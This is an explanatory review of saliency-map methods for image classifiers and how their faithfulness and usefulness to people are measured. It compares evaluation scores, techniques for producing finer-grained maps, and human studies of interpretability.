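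ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any of its parts is low. The all-1s map has a complexity of 1, so its ADCC is zero. Domeniconi and colleagues avoided this with a map they call HalfCAM, which is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying an image by HalfCAM only darkens it. If the model loses 10% of its confidence and the map stays the same when recomputed, ADCC is 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73, although the map contains no information about the image. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

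ROAD (Remove and Debias) removes a fraction of the pixels from the top of the saliency ranking, then repeats the test from the bottom. It fills the gaps with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which leaves fewer artificial edges than a constant colour. The score is the difference in class probability between the two tests, averaged here over fractions of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. HalfCAM scored badly on ROAD because almost all its pixels have the same saliency value, which makes both removal orders arbitrary.

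ROAD's gentler filling can also show when a gain on deletion is an artefact. WaFR's regression includes a term that favours connected groups of patches. When Danese and colleagues removed the term, deletion on ResNet50 improved by 0.012 and insertion worsened by 0.019, but the two versions' ROAD scores differed by no more than 0.001. Both versions used the same 16×16 grid, so a less coherent map can score better on deletion without any increase in resolution.

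Since ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, it doesn't measure how strongly a map highlights them. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value of one map to the power of 1/8, which turns 0.1 into 0.75 and makes the highlighted area look far larger. This didn't change the order of the pixels, so the ROAD score stayed at 0.71. Their proposed score, ARCC, replaces the Average Drop term in ADCC with ROAD, and it fell from 0.83 to 0.63 for the altered map.

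### Testing the measures against known evidence

To find out which measure tracks the quality of a map, Domeniconi and colleagues needed images in which they knew what the model used. They placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Colour, size, angle and position were random, and some shapes were very small, to make the test hard for coarse maps. All six classes had the same backgrounds, so a model couldn't use the background to tell them apart. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy on test images with new backgrounds.

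They then ran ten explanation methods and compared each map with the true shape using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. ARCC correlated best with this similarity and Average Drop worst. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images used to test explanations by removing body parts, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well, and Average Drop again did worst.

ARCC's lead over ROAD on the shapes is partly due to the comparison's design, since cosine similarity and ARCC both depend on the values in a map and ROAD doesn't. The comparison also treats the whole shape as evidence, but a network might recognise a triangle from one corner. A map that marked only that corner would then be faithful but score poorly.

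### Which measures favour broad, coarse maps

Cosine similarity strongly favours precise maps. If a uniform block completely covers an object, the similarity is the square root of the fraction of the block that the object fills. For example, a 20×20-pixel square inside a 64×64 block (four cells of a 7×7 grid) gives only 0.31. The other measures differ in how they score such a block.

| Measure | Effect of a broad, coarse map |
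|---|---|
| Average Drop | Improves, because more of the image stays visible |
| Complexity | Gets worse, because the average value rises |
| Coherency | Probably improves, because a small shift hardly changes the overlap of two large blobs |
| ROAD in steps of 20% | Changes little if all the evidence is among the top 20% of pixels |

The entry for ROAD follows from the size of its first step, which is 20 per cent of the image. In a 224×224 image, that is about 10,000 pixels, or a 100×100 square. An exact outline of a small object and a blob several times its size can both put the whole object inside that area, which leaves this form of ROAD little basis for telling them apart.

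ARCC combines these effects, and its penalty for breadth is mild until a map becomes very broad. With a coherency of 0.9 and a ROAD score of 0.6, ARCC is 0.79 for a map with an average value of 0.02, 0.77 for an average of 0.10, and 0.68 for an average of 0.40. Raising a map's contrast also lowers its average value, so it can improve ARCC without changing the ranking of the map's pixels.

*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) proposes a Compact Activation Score, which is higher when a small area has a large effect on the prediction. The score suits tasks where the evidence is known to occupy a small area, but it would penalise a correct map of a model that uses a whole landscape if it were used as a general test of faithfulness.

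Two measures can give the same broad map very different scores. On photographs of defective products from industrial inspection, Danese and colleagues measured how reliably RISE ranked defect pixels above the others. RISE scored 0.959 out of 1, which was not significantly different from WaFR's score. But only 3.1% of the total value in RISE's maps lay on the defects, almost the same as for a random map, while the figure for WaFR was 89.5%. RISE gives every pixel a positive value, so most of the total falls on the sound parts of the product, which are much larger than the defects.

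That second measure also depends on a convention. When Danese and colleagues kept WaFR's ranking but changed the values it assigned outside the selected areas, the share on the defects fell by 3 percentage points.

The Bologna study doesn't directly show how ARCC or ROAD would rank a 7×7 map against a finer one. In the test with known shapes, all the methods based on feature maps took them from the end of each network's shallowest stage, where the grids are much finer than in the last layer.

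## Can finer detail be had without optimising a mask for each image?

Several methods produce finer maps than Grad-CAM without optimising a mask for each image. They get the extra detail from pixel gradients, shallow layers, repeated views of the image, a second trained network, or a search through smaller and smaller blocks. In some, the fine outline follows edges in the photograph, whether or not the model used those edges.

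### Testing where the detail comes from

A common test, introduced by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. A map that explains the trained network should change. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) recount in *Smooth Deep Saliency* that some methods gave similar maps for trained and random networks.

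For a fine map, passing this test is weak evidence. Suppose a program multiplies an enlarged 7×7 heatmap by the output of an edge detector. Randomising the network's weights changes the heatmap, so the product also changes and passes the test. But all the fine detail comes from the edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

A stricter check would keep the coarse content and spoil only the detail, for example by mirroring the map within each 32×32 block. Each block would keep its average and its amount of detail, but the detail would be in the wrong places. If the mirrored map did as well as the original on pixel-by-pixel deletion and insertion, there would be no reason to trust the detail.

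### Pixel gradients

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are fast and give one value per pixel. Both are meant to improve on the ordinary gradient, which can miss important pixels. Suppose the class score rises from 0 to 0.9 as a pixel brightens from 0 to 0.5, and then stays level. At full brightness the gradient is zero, although the score would fall to 0 if the pixel were black.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image $x'$ to the real image $x$:

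$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Here *f* is the class score and *i* is the pixel. In the example, the gradient is 1.8 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.9, so the pixel gets 0.9 × (1 − 0) = 0.9.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over *n* copies of the image, each with different random noise $\varepsilon_s$:

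$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_s)}{\partial x_i}$$

SmoothGrad averages the maps from noisy copies of an image, so peaks that depend on exact pixel values partly cancel out, but the maps remain scattered. Englebert and colleagues used 50 noisy copies and still got misleading results on a photograph of oranges with smiles sketched on them, where SmoothGrad seemed to give more importance to a smile than to the texture of the fruit.

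Neither method uses a second network, so the gradients come from the explained model. But integrated gradients multiplies them by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the image and the baseline. A pixel with the baseline's colour always gets zero, and a pixel that contrasts strongly with the baseline gets a larger value for the same gradient. Some of the detail visible in the map can therefore come from the photograph. Drawing the map with and without this factor would show how much.

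### The grid patterns that downsampling leaves

Gradients can also contain a regular pattern caused by the network's design. ResNets shrink their feature maps by moving filters two positions at a time, which treats neighbouring cells unequally. Herdt and colleagues illustrate this with a 16×16 image and a 2×2 filter whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. Each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every 2×2 block and 1 at the other three.

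With a 3×3 filter, a cell meets one, two or four of the nine weights, depending on whether its row and column are odd or even. The pattern still repeats every two cells. It matters most for maps computed in the middle of the network, which Herdt and colleagues favour as a compromise between noisy pixel maps and coarse last-layer maps. They tested three remedies, leaving the first downsampling convolution unchanged in each case:

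- **Surrogate layers.** Two ordinary convolutions with a bilinear reduction between them replace each downsampling convolution. Herdt and colleagues trained them to reproduce the original layer's output and kept the rest of the network fixed.
- **Averaged gradients.** The network runs as usual. In the backward pass, the program makes four copies of the gradient, shifted by zero or one cell in each direction, and averages them. In the 2×2 example, every pixel then gets 0.5.
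- **Averaged inputs.** The program runs each downsampling convolution on four shifted inputs and averages the outputs, which also changes the network's predictions.

The last three columns below are averages for DeepLift, which takes the difference between an image's score and a baseline's score and divides it among the inputs. A higher deletion score is worse.

| Remedy | ResNet34 accuracy | ResNet50 accuracy | Fall in total variation | Insertion | Deletion |
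|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.29% | 76.15% | – | – | – |
| Surrogate layers | 73.12% | 76.05% | 10.5% | +2.1% | +11.8% |
| Averaged gradients | 73.29% | 76.15% | 13.9% | +0.8% | +16.2% |
| Averaged inputs | 53.25% | 73.00% | 17.2% | −7.0% | +44.2% |

The maps did worse on deletion as they became smoother. If downsampling does make the network depend on some pixels more than others, the pattern partly reflects how the network behaves, and removing it makes the map easier to read but less faithful. Another drawback of surrogate layers is that the map then explains a slightly different network.

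Maps from the middle of the network did well overall. On ResNet50, DeepLift's best insertion score was 0.706, on a 14×14 grid, and its best deletion score was 0.044, on a 56×56 grid. Grad-CAM scored 0.684 for insertion and 0.147 for deletion. But the two DeepLift scores came from different layers, each the best of many, whereas Grad-CAM had only one layer.

When Herdt and colleagues randomised more and more of a ResNet34, the scores generally got worse, as they should. But on deletion, a map from the fully random network did slightly better than enlarged random noise, so some of the map's apparent faithfulness must come from the architecture rather than from what the network learned.

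### Detail from shallow layers

Where Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, LayerCAM gives every cell its own, which is the gradient at that cell if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Suppose a feature map for vertical edges has the value 2 on both a cat and a fence, with gradients of 0.4 on the cat and −0.1 on the fence. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.15 and gives both places 0.3. LayerCAM gives the cat 0.8 and the fence 0, but its map is noisier because single gradients vary much more than their average.

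Poly-CAM, the method of Englebert and colleagues, avoids gradients. It weights each feature map by using it as a mask on the image and measuring the class probability when the marked area is shown alone, hidden, or both. It then starts from the last layer's map and works towards the input:

$$P_l = \mathrm{LNorm}(C_l) \odot \mathrm{up}(P_{l+1})$$

Here $C_l$ is the class map from layer *l*, and the operation up enlarges the coarser result to the same grid. LNorm divides each value in $C_l$ by the average of its block. If a coarse cell has the value 0.8 and the four finer cells inside it have the values 3, 1, 0 and 0, their average is 1. Ignoring interpolation, the new values are 2.4, 0.8, 0 and 0, which still average 0.8. The deeper layers therefore determine the block's overall importance, and the shallower layer determines how that importance is distributed within the block.

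Englebert and colleagues compared these methods with the usual last-layer Grad-CAM map, scoring all of them by pixel. Each entry lists the deletion score, then the insertion score. The Poly-CAM row uses the version that both shows and hides the marked areas.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.31 / 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.14 / 0.58 | 0.30 / 0.65 |
| Poly-CAM | 0.15 / 0.61 | 0.28 / 0.67 |

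Poly-CAM improved both scores slightly on both networks. In a photograph of a spotted salamander, it was the only method to pick out the spots. It passed the randomisation test on VGG16, but that test can't show whether the network used the spots. Shallow layers respond to spots and edges whatever the class, so this is a good case for the mirroring check. Covering the spots with the salamander's background colour would be a simpler test for this one image.

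RefineCAM, which Domeniconi and colleagues introduced alongside ARCC, combines layers by multiplication. It enlarges the map from each chosen layer to image size and computes

$$L^c_{l,\mathrm{Refine}} = \prod_{l' \ge l} L^c_{l'}$$

where the product covers layer *l* and all the deeper layers on the list. A final step rescales the result to between 0 and 1. A pixel with the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 in three layers gets 0.65 before rescaling. An edge in the background with 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 gets 0.03. The product is high only where all the layers agree, so RefineCAM can remove noise but can't recover a region that one of the maps has missed.

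Domeniconi and colleagues applied RefineCAM to five methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. ScoreCAM masks the image with each feature map and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight, ShapleyCAM takes its weights from game theory, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by pixel-level gradients. Swin-Tiny is a small transformer, and the other three networks are convolutional. The table shows ARCC scores before and after refinement, and higher scores are better.

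| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

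Refinement raised ARCC in 13 of the 20 cases. It lowered the score for Guided Grad-CAM on every network and for four of the five methods on Swin-Tiny, where ShapleyCAM's score fell by two thirds. Refinement may work less well on Swin-Tiny because maps from its different layers agree less often, in which case multiplying them would remove evidence as well as noise.

Both scores in each pair are for maps from the network's shallowest stage, so the table shows that RefineCAM usually improves a noisy shallow map, but not that the result is better than the last-layer map most people use. The last-layer map may even account for most of the gain, since it is normally one of the factors in the product. Scoring it alone would show whether RefineCAM improves on it and how much of the gain comes from it.

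Another experiment by Domeniconi and colleagues suggests that some of the gain comes from contrast. They compared the product with the geometric mean, which is a root of the product and so keeps the pixels in the same order. The product still had the higher ARCC for four of the five methods, for example 0.70 against 0.64 with ScoreCAM. This difference can't come from ROAD, because the pixel order is the same. Multiplying values below 1 lowers a map's average, which improves the complexity part of ARCC even if the added detail is wrong.

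Eshghi and colleagues warn more generally that high resolution can amplify noise when a map is only weakly tied to the class.

### Detail from repeated views

Shifting the image can help a coarse grid locate something more precisely. Suppose a network responds to a mark 20 to 30 pixels from the left edge, and each cell of its grid is 32 pixels wide. In the original image, the first cell responds. When the image moves 16 pixels to the right, the second cell responds, which now covers pixels 16 to 47 of the original. The mark must be where the two cells overlap, between pixels 16 and 31.

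Augmented Grad-CAM, which Morbidelli and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds a high-resolution map from the low-resolution maps of many altered copies of an image. The example assumes that each cell responds only to the pixels beneath it. Wide receptive fields weaken that assumption, so real maps gain less precision than calculated in the example.

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, in *CAMERAS* (2021), enlarge the image instead. Their method has four steps:

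1. Enlarge the image in seven steps, up to about 1,000×1,000 pixels. At the largest size, a ResNet's last grid has about 31×31 cells, each covering about 7×7 pixels of the original.
2. Run each copy through the network and discard any copy that changes the predicted class.
3. Resize the last layer's feature maps and gradients to the original image size, and average each over the remaining copies.
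4. Multiply the averaged feature maps by the averaged gradients cell by cell, add the results and set negative totals to zero.

*SESS* (Tursun, Denman and colleagues, 2022) also cuts the enlarged copies into 224×224 patches. It runs an existing saliency method on each patch, puts the resulting maps back in their places and averages them, giving more weight to patches with a high score for the class. Patches with low scores can be skipped to save time.

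Both teams used the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of a map lies on the right object. The percentages below are for COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes. The second number in each entry covers only the difficult images, which have small objects and distracting ones.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 54.2 / 49.0 | 57.3 / 52.3 |
| CAMERAS | 55.4 / 50.7 | 69.9 / 66.4 |
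| Grad-CAM with SESS | 62.0 / 57.8 | 67.0 / 63.2 |

The gains on ResNet50 are large, but the pointing game checks only one pixel, and maps score well on it by finding the object a person would choose. Tursun and colleagues also measured deletion and insertion, and on these SESS made much less difference to Grad-CAM. On ResNet50, deletion improved from 0.121 to 0.113 and insertion from 0.681 to 0.686. On VGG16, insertion got slightly worse. SESS therefore seems much better at finding small objects than at showing which pixels determined the original prediction.

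The detail in these maps comes from the network being explained, because the methods add no second network or edge detector. Jalwana and colleagues stress this point, and their maps changed as soon as they randomised the final layer. In the "chocolate sauce" photograph, CAMERAS marked the spoon, as Fong and Vedaldi's optimised mask had.

But the network was responding to different images. In an enlarged copy, a bird's eye may be as big as the whole head was in the original, and a patch may contain the eye without the rest of the bird, so the network can reach the same class from different evidence. Jalwana and colleagues argue that larger copies must give more accurate maps because interpolation has less to fill in, which assumes that all the copies share a single true map. To check a detail, a user can cover it in the original image at its original size and see whether the class score falls.

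### Detail from trained components

A trained network can learn to draw sharp maps quickly, but it also brings in information from its own training. Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues (2021), in *F-CAM*, attach a decoder to a classifier. The decoder enlarges the feature maps in stages and outputs a foreground map and a background map at image size. The training objective includes

$$-\log g(X)_y + \alpha\sum_{p \in \Omega'} H(Y_p, S_p) + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(S, X)$$

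The first term is the usual loss for predicting class *y* from image *X*. The second compares the decoder's output *S* with provisional labels *Y* at a few random pixels. These labels come from an ordinary coarse heatmap, where high values count as foreground and the lowest as background. The third term favours giving nearby pixels of similar colour the same label. A further constraint pushes both foreground and background to be large, so they compete for pixels.

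This is a sensible way to find whole objects, which was F-CAM's purpose. Belharbi and colleagues judged their maps by how well they located birds and other objects, and treat it as a fault that ordinary heatmaps cover only small, distinctive parts. But if the classifier recognises a species by its head, a heatmap that covers only the head is faithful, and F-CAM's colour and size terms would tend to extend it over the rest of the bird.

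A learned masker is a second network, trained on many images to find regions that change the classifier's score. Given an image, it outputs a mask directly. AHA, the pixel-level method trained on approximate deletion and insertion scores, is a recent example. In *Believe The HiPe*, Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) object that such explanations are separate from the model they explain and are liable to be tuned until they look sensible to people. They also note that a new classifier needs a new masker.

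The objection is partly right. Training uses the classifier's responses, so the masker can learn what that classifier generally relies on. But a masker that receives only the image will give the same map after someone randomises the classifier's weights. For a fair test, researchers would have to retrain the masker for the random classifier, or use images on which the real classifier relies on something unusual. AHA's optional extra steps reduce the problem by using the classifier again for each image, but they also bring back some per-image optimisation.

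Feature upsamplers enlarge the feature maps themselves, usually before another method turns them into a heatmap. Couairon, Chambon and colleagues (2025), in *JAFAR*, use attention to decide how to mix the coarse features at each pixel:

$$\hat{F} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)F$$

*F* holds the coarse features. *Q* describes the colour, texture and position of each output pixel, *K* describes each coarse cell using both the image and the features, and *d* is the length of these descriptions. Each output is a weighted average of coarse features, as in bilinear interpolation, but the weights depend on the image as well as on distance. For example, bilinear interpolation mixes the features of a cell on a black bird and a cell on a pale sky equally at the point halfway between them, while JAFAR can give a black pixel there mostly the bird's features and a pale pixel mostly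 the sky's.

To train JAFAR, Couairon and colleagues shrank images by a factor of two to four and ran both the original and smaller versions through the vision network. JAFAR learned to predict the larger version's features from the smaller version's features and the larger image. Its training targets came from the network being explained, which is a better basis for an explanation than object outlines drawn by people. But none of these targets had one feature per pixel, so JAFAR's finest details are extrapolated.

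They then enlarged Grad-CAM maps from 14×14 to 224×224 for 2,000 photographs that a vision transformer had classified correctly. Complexity here is the share of pixels with a value above zero. Lower scores are better for Average Drop and complexity, and higher scores are better for coherency and ADCC.

| Enlargement | Average Drop | Coherency | Complexity | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 19.0 | 88.8 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
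| FeatUp | 15.3 | 91.6 | 58.2 | 64.3 |
| LiFT | 66.9 | 65.2 | 9.4 | 53.0 |
| JAFAR | 17.4 | 91.4 | 44.1 | 73.3 |

JAFAR raised ADCC by 11.6 points over bilinear interpolation. Almost all of this gain comes from lower complexity. Putting JAFAR's complexity into the formula with the other two bilinear values gives 72.3. JAFAR marked 44% of the image instead of 60% without increasing Average Drop, which is some evidence that the network didn't need the area JAFAR left out. A better test would raise the threshold on the bilinear map until it also marked 44%, and then compare the two Average Drops. If they were equal, the improvement would come from marking less of the image, not from the sharper outline.

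JAFAR's outlines depend on the image by design. Randomising the network being explained would change the features but not the image's edges, so it would be a poor test of the outlines. A better test would give JAFAR a recoloured guide image with the original coarse features. Any edge that moved or disappeared would have come from the guide.

A trained upsampler can also damage an explanation. LiFT's map marked very little of the image, and masking the image with it lost two thirds of the model's confidence. *Upsample Anything* (2025) notes that upsamplers trained on a dataset, including LiFT and JAFAR, often do worse on unfamiliar networks, resolutions or kinds of image. JAFAR also needs separate training for each vision network. *AnyUp* (Wimmer, Truong and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement with a single upsampler for any vision network. This is more convenient, but an upsampler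 trained without the network being explained cannot learn fine-scale behaviour specific to that network.

### Coarse-to-fine search

Hierarchical Perturbation, or HiPe, gets its detail by changing the image and measuring the model's response. Cooper and colleagues designed it to avoid testing small blocks in places where large ones had little effect. It works as follows on a 224×224 image:

1. Divide the image into an 8×8 grid and take every overlapping block of 2×2 cells. This gives 49 blocks, each 56×56 pixels.
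2. Replace one block at a time with its average colour, run the model and add any fall in the class score to the map over that block.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest values in the map.
4. Halve the width of the cells and repeat, testing only blocks that contain a value at or above the threshold. Stop when the blocks reach the minimum size or none passes.

Testing every block would take 225 runs in the second round and 961 in the third. HiPe skips most of these runs if the evidence covers only a small area. The map has fine detail in the important regions and large blocks elsewhere, so a viewer can see which regions HiPe tested in smaller blocks.

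HiPe uses no second network, and its map's edges come from the grid instead of the photograph. It also tests each block alone, so it can't assemble scattered dots that disrupt the image together, as a mask optimiser can. Replacing a block with a flat colour creates artificial edges, but Cooper and colleagues found that smoothing them made the results slightly worse.

Testing each block on its own can miss evidence that appears in more than one place. If a kitchen photograph contains an oven and a microwave, and either is enough for the prediction, hiding one may barely change the score. HiPe can then discard both in the first round and never examine them in detail. A simple check is to hide all the discarded regions at once. If the score falls sharply, the map has missed evidence that affects the score only when several regions are hidden together.

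On COCO photographs, HiPe had an insertion score of 0.68 and a deletion score of 0.43, compared with 0.67 and 0.41 for Grad-CAM and 0.65 and 0.40 for RISE. It was slightly better than both on insertion and slightly worse on deletion, the opposite of what usually happens when a map becomes finer. One likely reason is that HiPe adds the finer values to those from its large blocks, so its highest-ranked pixels tend to form connected areas.

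These scores give little reason to prefer HiPe to Grad-CAM for ordinary photographs. HiPe is more likely to be the better choice when objects are small and images are very large, or when a model's internal layers are inaccessible. In one example, chosen to show how much methods can differ, HiPe and Grad-CAM both found a fork that RISE missed. Cooper and colleagues used HiPe on high-resolution biopsy images, where the immune cells of interest were small and far apart.

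## Do people understand coarse maps or fine maps better?

In the largest experiment on this question, people learned most from coarse maps when a network relied on the background of a photograph, but slightly more from some fine maps when a network relied on small details of a leaf. The maps came from different methods, so resolution may not be the cause. A map can also look convincing without helping anyone predict what the network will do, so asking people which map they prefer doesn't settle the question either.

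### Learning to predict a network

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured understanding by whether people could predict a network's output on new images. They recruited 1,150 people online and gave each person one task and one kind of map, or no map at all. The procedure was as follows:

1. Study five images, each with the network's prediction and, in most groups, a saliency map.
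2. Predict the network's output for seven new images without maps. The five study images stay available for reference.
3. Repeat both steps twice with different images.

Hiding the maps in the second step matters because a map can reveal the answer. If its appearance simply depended on the predicted class, people who saw it could score perfectly without learning how the network reached its predictions.

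Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw maps from different methods and one saw no maps. The eighth saw control maps, which marked visually striking areas of the image without using the network. This group showed whether having any map made people pay more attention.

People had to pass a practice exercise, a quiz on the instructions and an attention check in each session. Only 723 passed, so the results describe people who had already managed to use a map in a simple exercise.

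In the first task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves mainly by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, and the network seemed to rely on their veins or edges. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet50 often confused. In both animal tasks, half of the network's predictions were wrong, so a person who always named the right animal would score 50% at predicting the network's output.

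For each session, Colin and colleagues divided the accuracy of people who had studied maps by the accuracy of those who had not:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after studying maps}}{\text{accuracy after studying no maps}}$$

In the first session with huskies and wolves, the Grad-CAM group predicted the network's output correctly 77.6% of the time and the group without maps did so 55.7% of the time, a ratio of 1.39. The final score combines the ratios from all three sessions.

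### Which maps helped

An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant improvement over no map. "Gradient × input" multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Each occlusion map had roughly 10×10 values, because the patch that covered part of the image was a tenth of the image's width and moved by its own width each time.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
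| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Pixel gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

When the network relied on the background, Grad-CAM helped most, followed by occlusion, the other coarse method. On leaves, the three methods that significantly beat the baseline all work at pixel level, but gradient × input, which also works at pixel level, did not significantly beat it. No method helped with the foxes.

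The result for the background is much stronger than the result for leaves. Grad-CAM led the ordinary pixel gradient by 0.28 on huskies and wolves, while the pixel gradient led by 0.03 on leaves. The reported significance tests compared each method with the baseline, not fine methods with coarse ones. On leaves, integrated gradients passed with 1.11 and Grad-CAM failed with 1.10, but a gap of 0.01 is no evidence that one helps more than the other.

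The accuracy in each session also makes the advantage of fine maps on leaves look fragile.

| Task | Map | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| | Pixel gradient | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% |
| | Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| Leaves | None | 70.1% | 76.8% | 78.6% |
| | Pixel gradient | 83.2% | 88.7% | 82.4% |
| | Grad-CAM | 81.9% | 83.5% | 82.4% |

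By the third session on leaves, the pixel-gradient and Grad-CAM groups were equally accurate. With huskies and wolves, people who saw pixel gradients started slightly below the group without maps but finished 10 percentage points above it. They may have needed more examples to see that the scattered dots lay mostly on the background. Grad-CAM's advantage might therefore have been smaller in a longer experiment.

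### Should the grain of the map match the grain of the feature?

Colin and colleagues suggest that different maps suit features of different sizes. A pixel-gradient map may break a large feature, such as a snowy background, into many small patches, because the gradient can change abruptly from one pixel to the next. A viewer then can't easily tell whether the network used the snow as a whole or some complicated combination of small details. Grad-CAM instead marks the snow as one broad area.

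A pixel-level map can follow a feature as small as a leaf vein. A single cell of a Grad-CAM or occlusion map may cover the vein, the tissue beside it and part of the leaf's edge, so the viewer has to work out which of these the network used. Colin and colleagues think people therefore needed longer to notice the right feature with coarse maps, but their timings offer little support for this. The Grad-CAM group averaged 155 seconds in total on the leaf task, the shortest time of the six methods, compared with 213 seconds for the pixel-gradient group. It was also nearly as accurate as the pixel-gradient group in the first session.

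The occlusion results give the hypothesis some support. Occlusion and Grad-CAM work in very different ways, but both produce coarse maps and both did well on the background task. This makes it less likely that Grad-CAM did well because of some property other than its coarseness.

SmoothGrad's scores are harder to explain by resolution. Its maps have as many values as the pixel gradient's, but it scored 1.20 on huskies and wolves, against 1.06 for the pixel gradient, and almost matched occlusion. It also tied for the best score on leaves. SmoothGrad averages the pixel gradient over noisy copies of the image, so reducing noise may matter as much as choosing a coarser grid. Colin and colleagues mention this smoothing when explaining why SmoothGrad helped with the background.

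The methods also differ in how faithfully they reflect the network, and the tasks differ in more than feature size. Most people know what a wolf looks like but have never compared Betulaceae leaves with Celastraceae leaves. With one background task and one leaf task, the experiment can't separate the effect of feature size from the effects of familiarity with the subject or differences between the networks. Colin and colleagues proposed the hypothesis to explain results they already had, so it still needs to be tested separately.

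### Why no map helped with the foxes

A saliency map shows where the evidence is, but not what the network detected there. If a map marks a fox's ear, the network may have responded to the ear's shape, its colour or the texture of its fur. A finer map could mark the tip of the ear more precisely and still not show which of these the network responded to.

Colin and colleagues propose that this matters most when the marked areas look alike in both classes. Snow and grass are easy to tell apart once a map highlights them, but the ears of two kinds of fox are not. To test the idea, they cut out the areas each method ranked highest and measured how similar the two classes looked there, using a computer measure that approximates human judgements.

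The similarity scores ranged from 0.241 to 0.309 for huskies and wolves and from 0.378 to 0.410 for foxes, which fits the proposal that maps may stop being useful above some level of similarity. But the areas marked by integrated gradients on leaves scored 0.411, higher than any score for foxes, and those maps still helped significantly. Similarity may be part of the explanation, but these results don't support a fixed cut-off.

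### Map complexity and deletion scores

Simpler maps might be easier to learn from, and enlarged coarse maps are usually simpler than pixel-level ones. Colin and colleagues estimated each map's complexity from the size of its JPEG file. Smooth blobs compress into much smaller files than speckle does, so a larger file indicates a more complex map.

Less complex maps were more useful on the husky and wolf task, and the correlation was strong. The results on the leaf task were inconclusive. Complexity was similar across all three tasks, so it doesn't explain why maps helped with these two but not with the fox task.

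This measure can't separate the effects of noise and resolution, because a smooth 224×224 map and an enlarged 7×7 map can both produce small files. The result for huskies and wolves is therefore as consistent with a benefit from smoothing as with one from a coarser grid.

The relationship between deletion scores and usefulness was weak and possibly negative, and some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful to people. Insertion scores predicted usefulness no better, and neither did μFidelity, which tests whether the values a map gives to groups of pixels match the effect of removing those groups.

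Resolution may explain part of this mismatch. Finer maps usually score better on deletion, as in the comparisons of optimised masks, but pixel-level detail can make a large feature harder to recognise, so choosing a map by its deletion score could favour a less readable one. This is an inference, because Colin and colleagues didn't vary resolution. They also tested only six methods per task, so a single unusual method can change a correlation considerably.

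Faithfulness can still matter despite the weak correlation. The control maps were unrelated to the network, and in both animal tasks people who studied them did slightly worse than people with no maps. The results suggest that these scores can't replace a test with people.

### More information on a coarse grid

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) compared Grad-CAM with the optimised masks of I-GOS. They also tested a new kind of explanation, the structured attention graph, which shows several parts of an image, each enough for the network to recognise the image.

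A program builds a graph by dividing the image into a 7×7 grid and looking for small sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the network's original confidence. It selects up to three sets that overlap as little as possible. It then removes one patch at a time from each set and shows how far the confidence falls. The graph for a photograph of a goldfinch might start with separate views of the head and the wing, then show how much confidence the network loses without part of the head.

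The study had 60 students in three groups, each using one kind of explanation. For each of ten ImageNet photographs, the students saw two copies with different areas hidden and chose the one they thought the network would more confidently assign to the original class. They answered once without an explanation and once with one. Guessing would give an average of five correct answers.

| Explanation | Average correct out of 10 | Standard deviation |
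|---|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| I-GOS | 5.4 | 1.2 |
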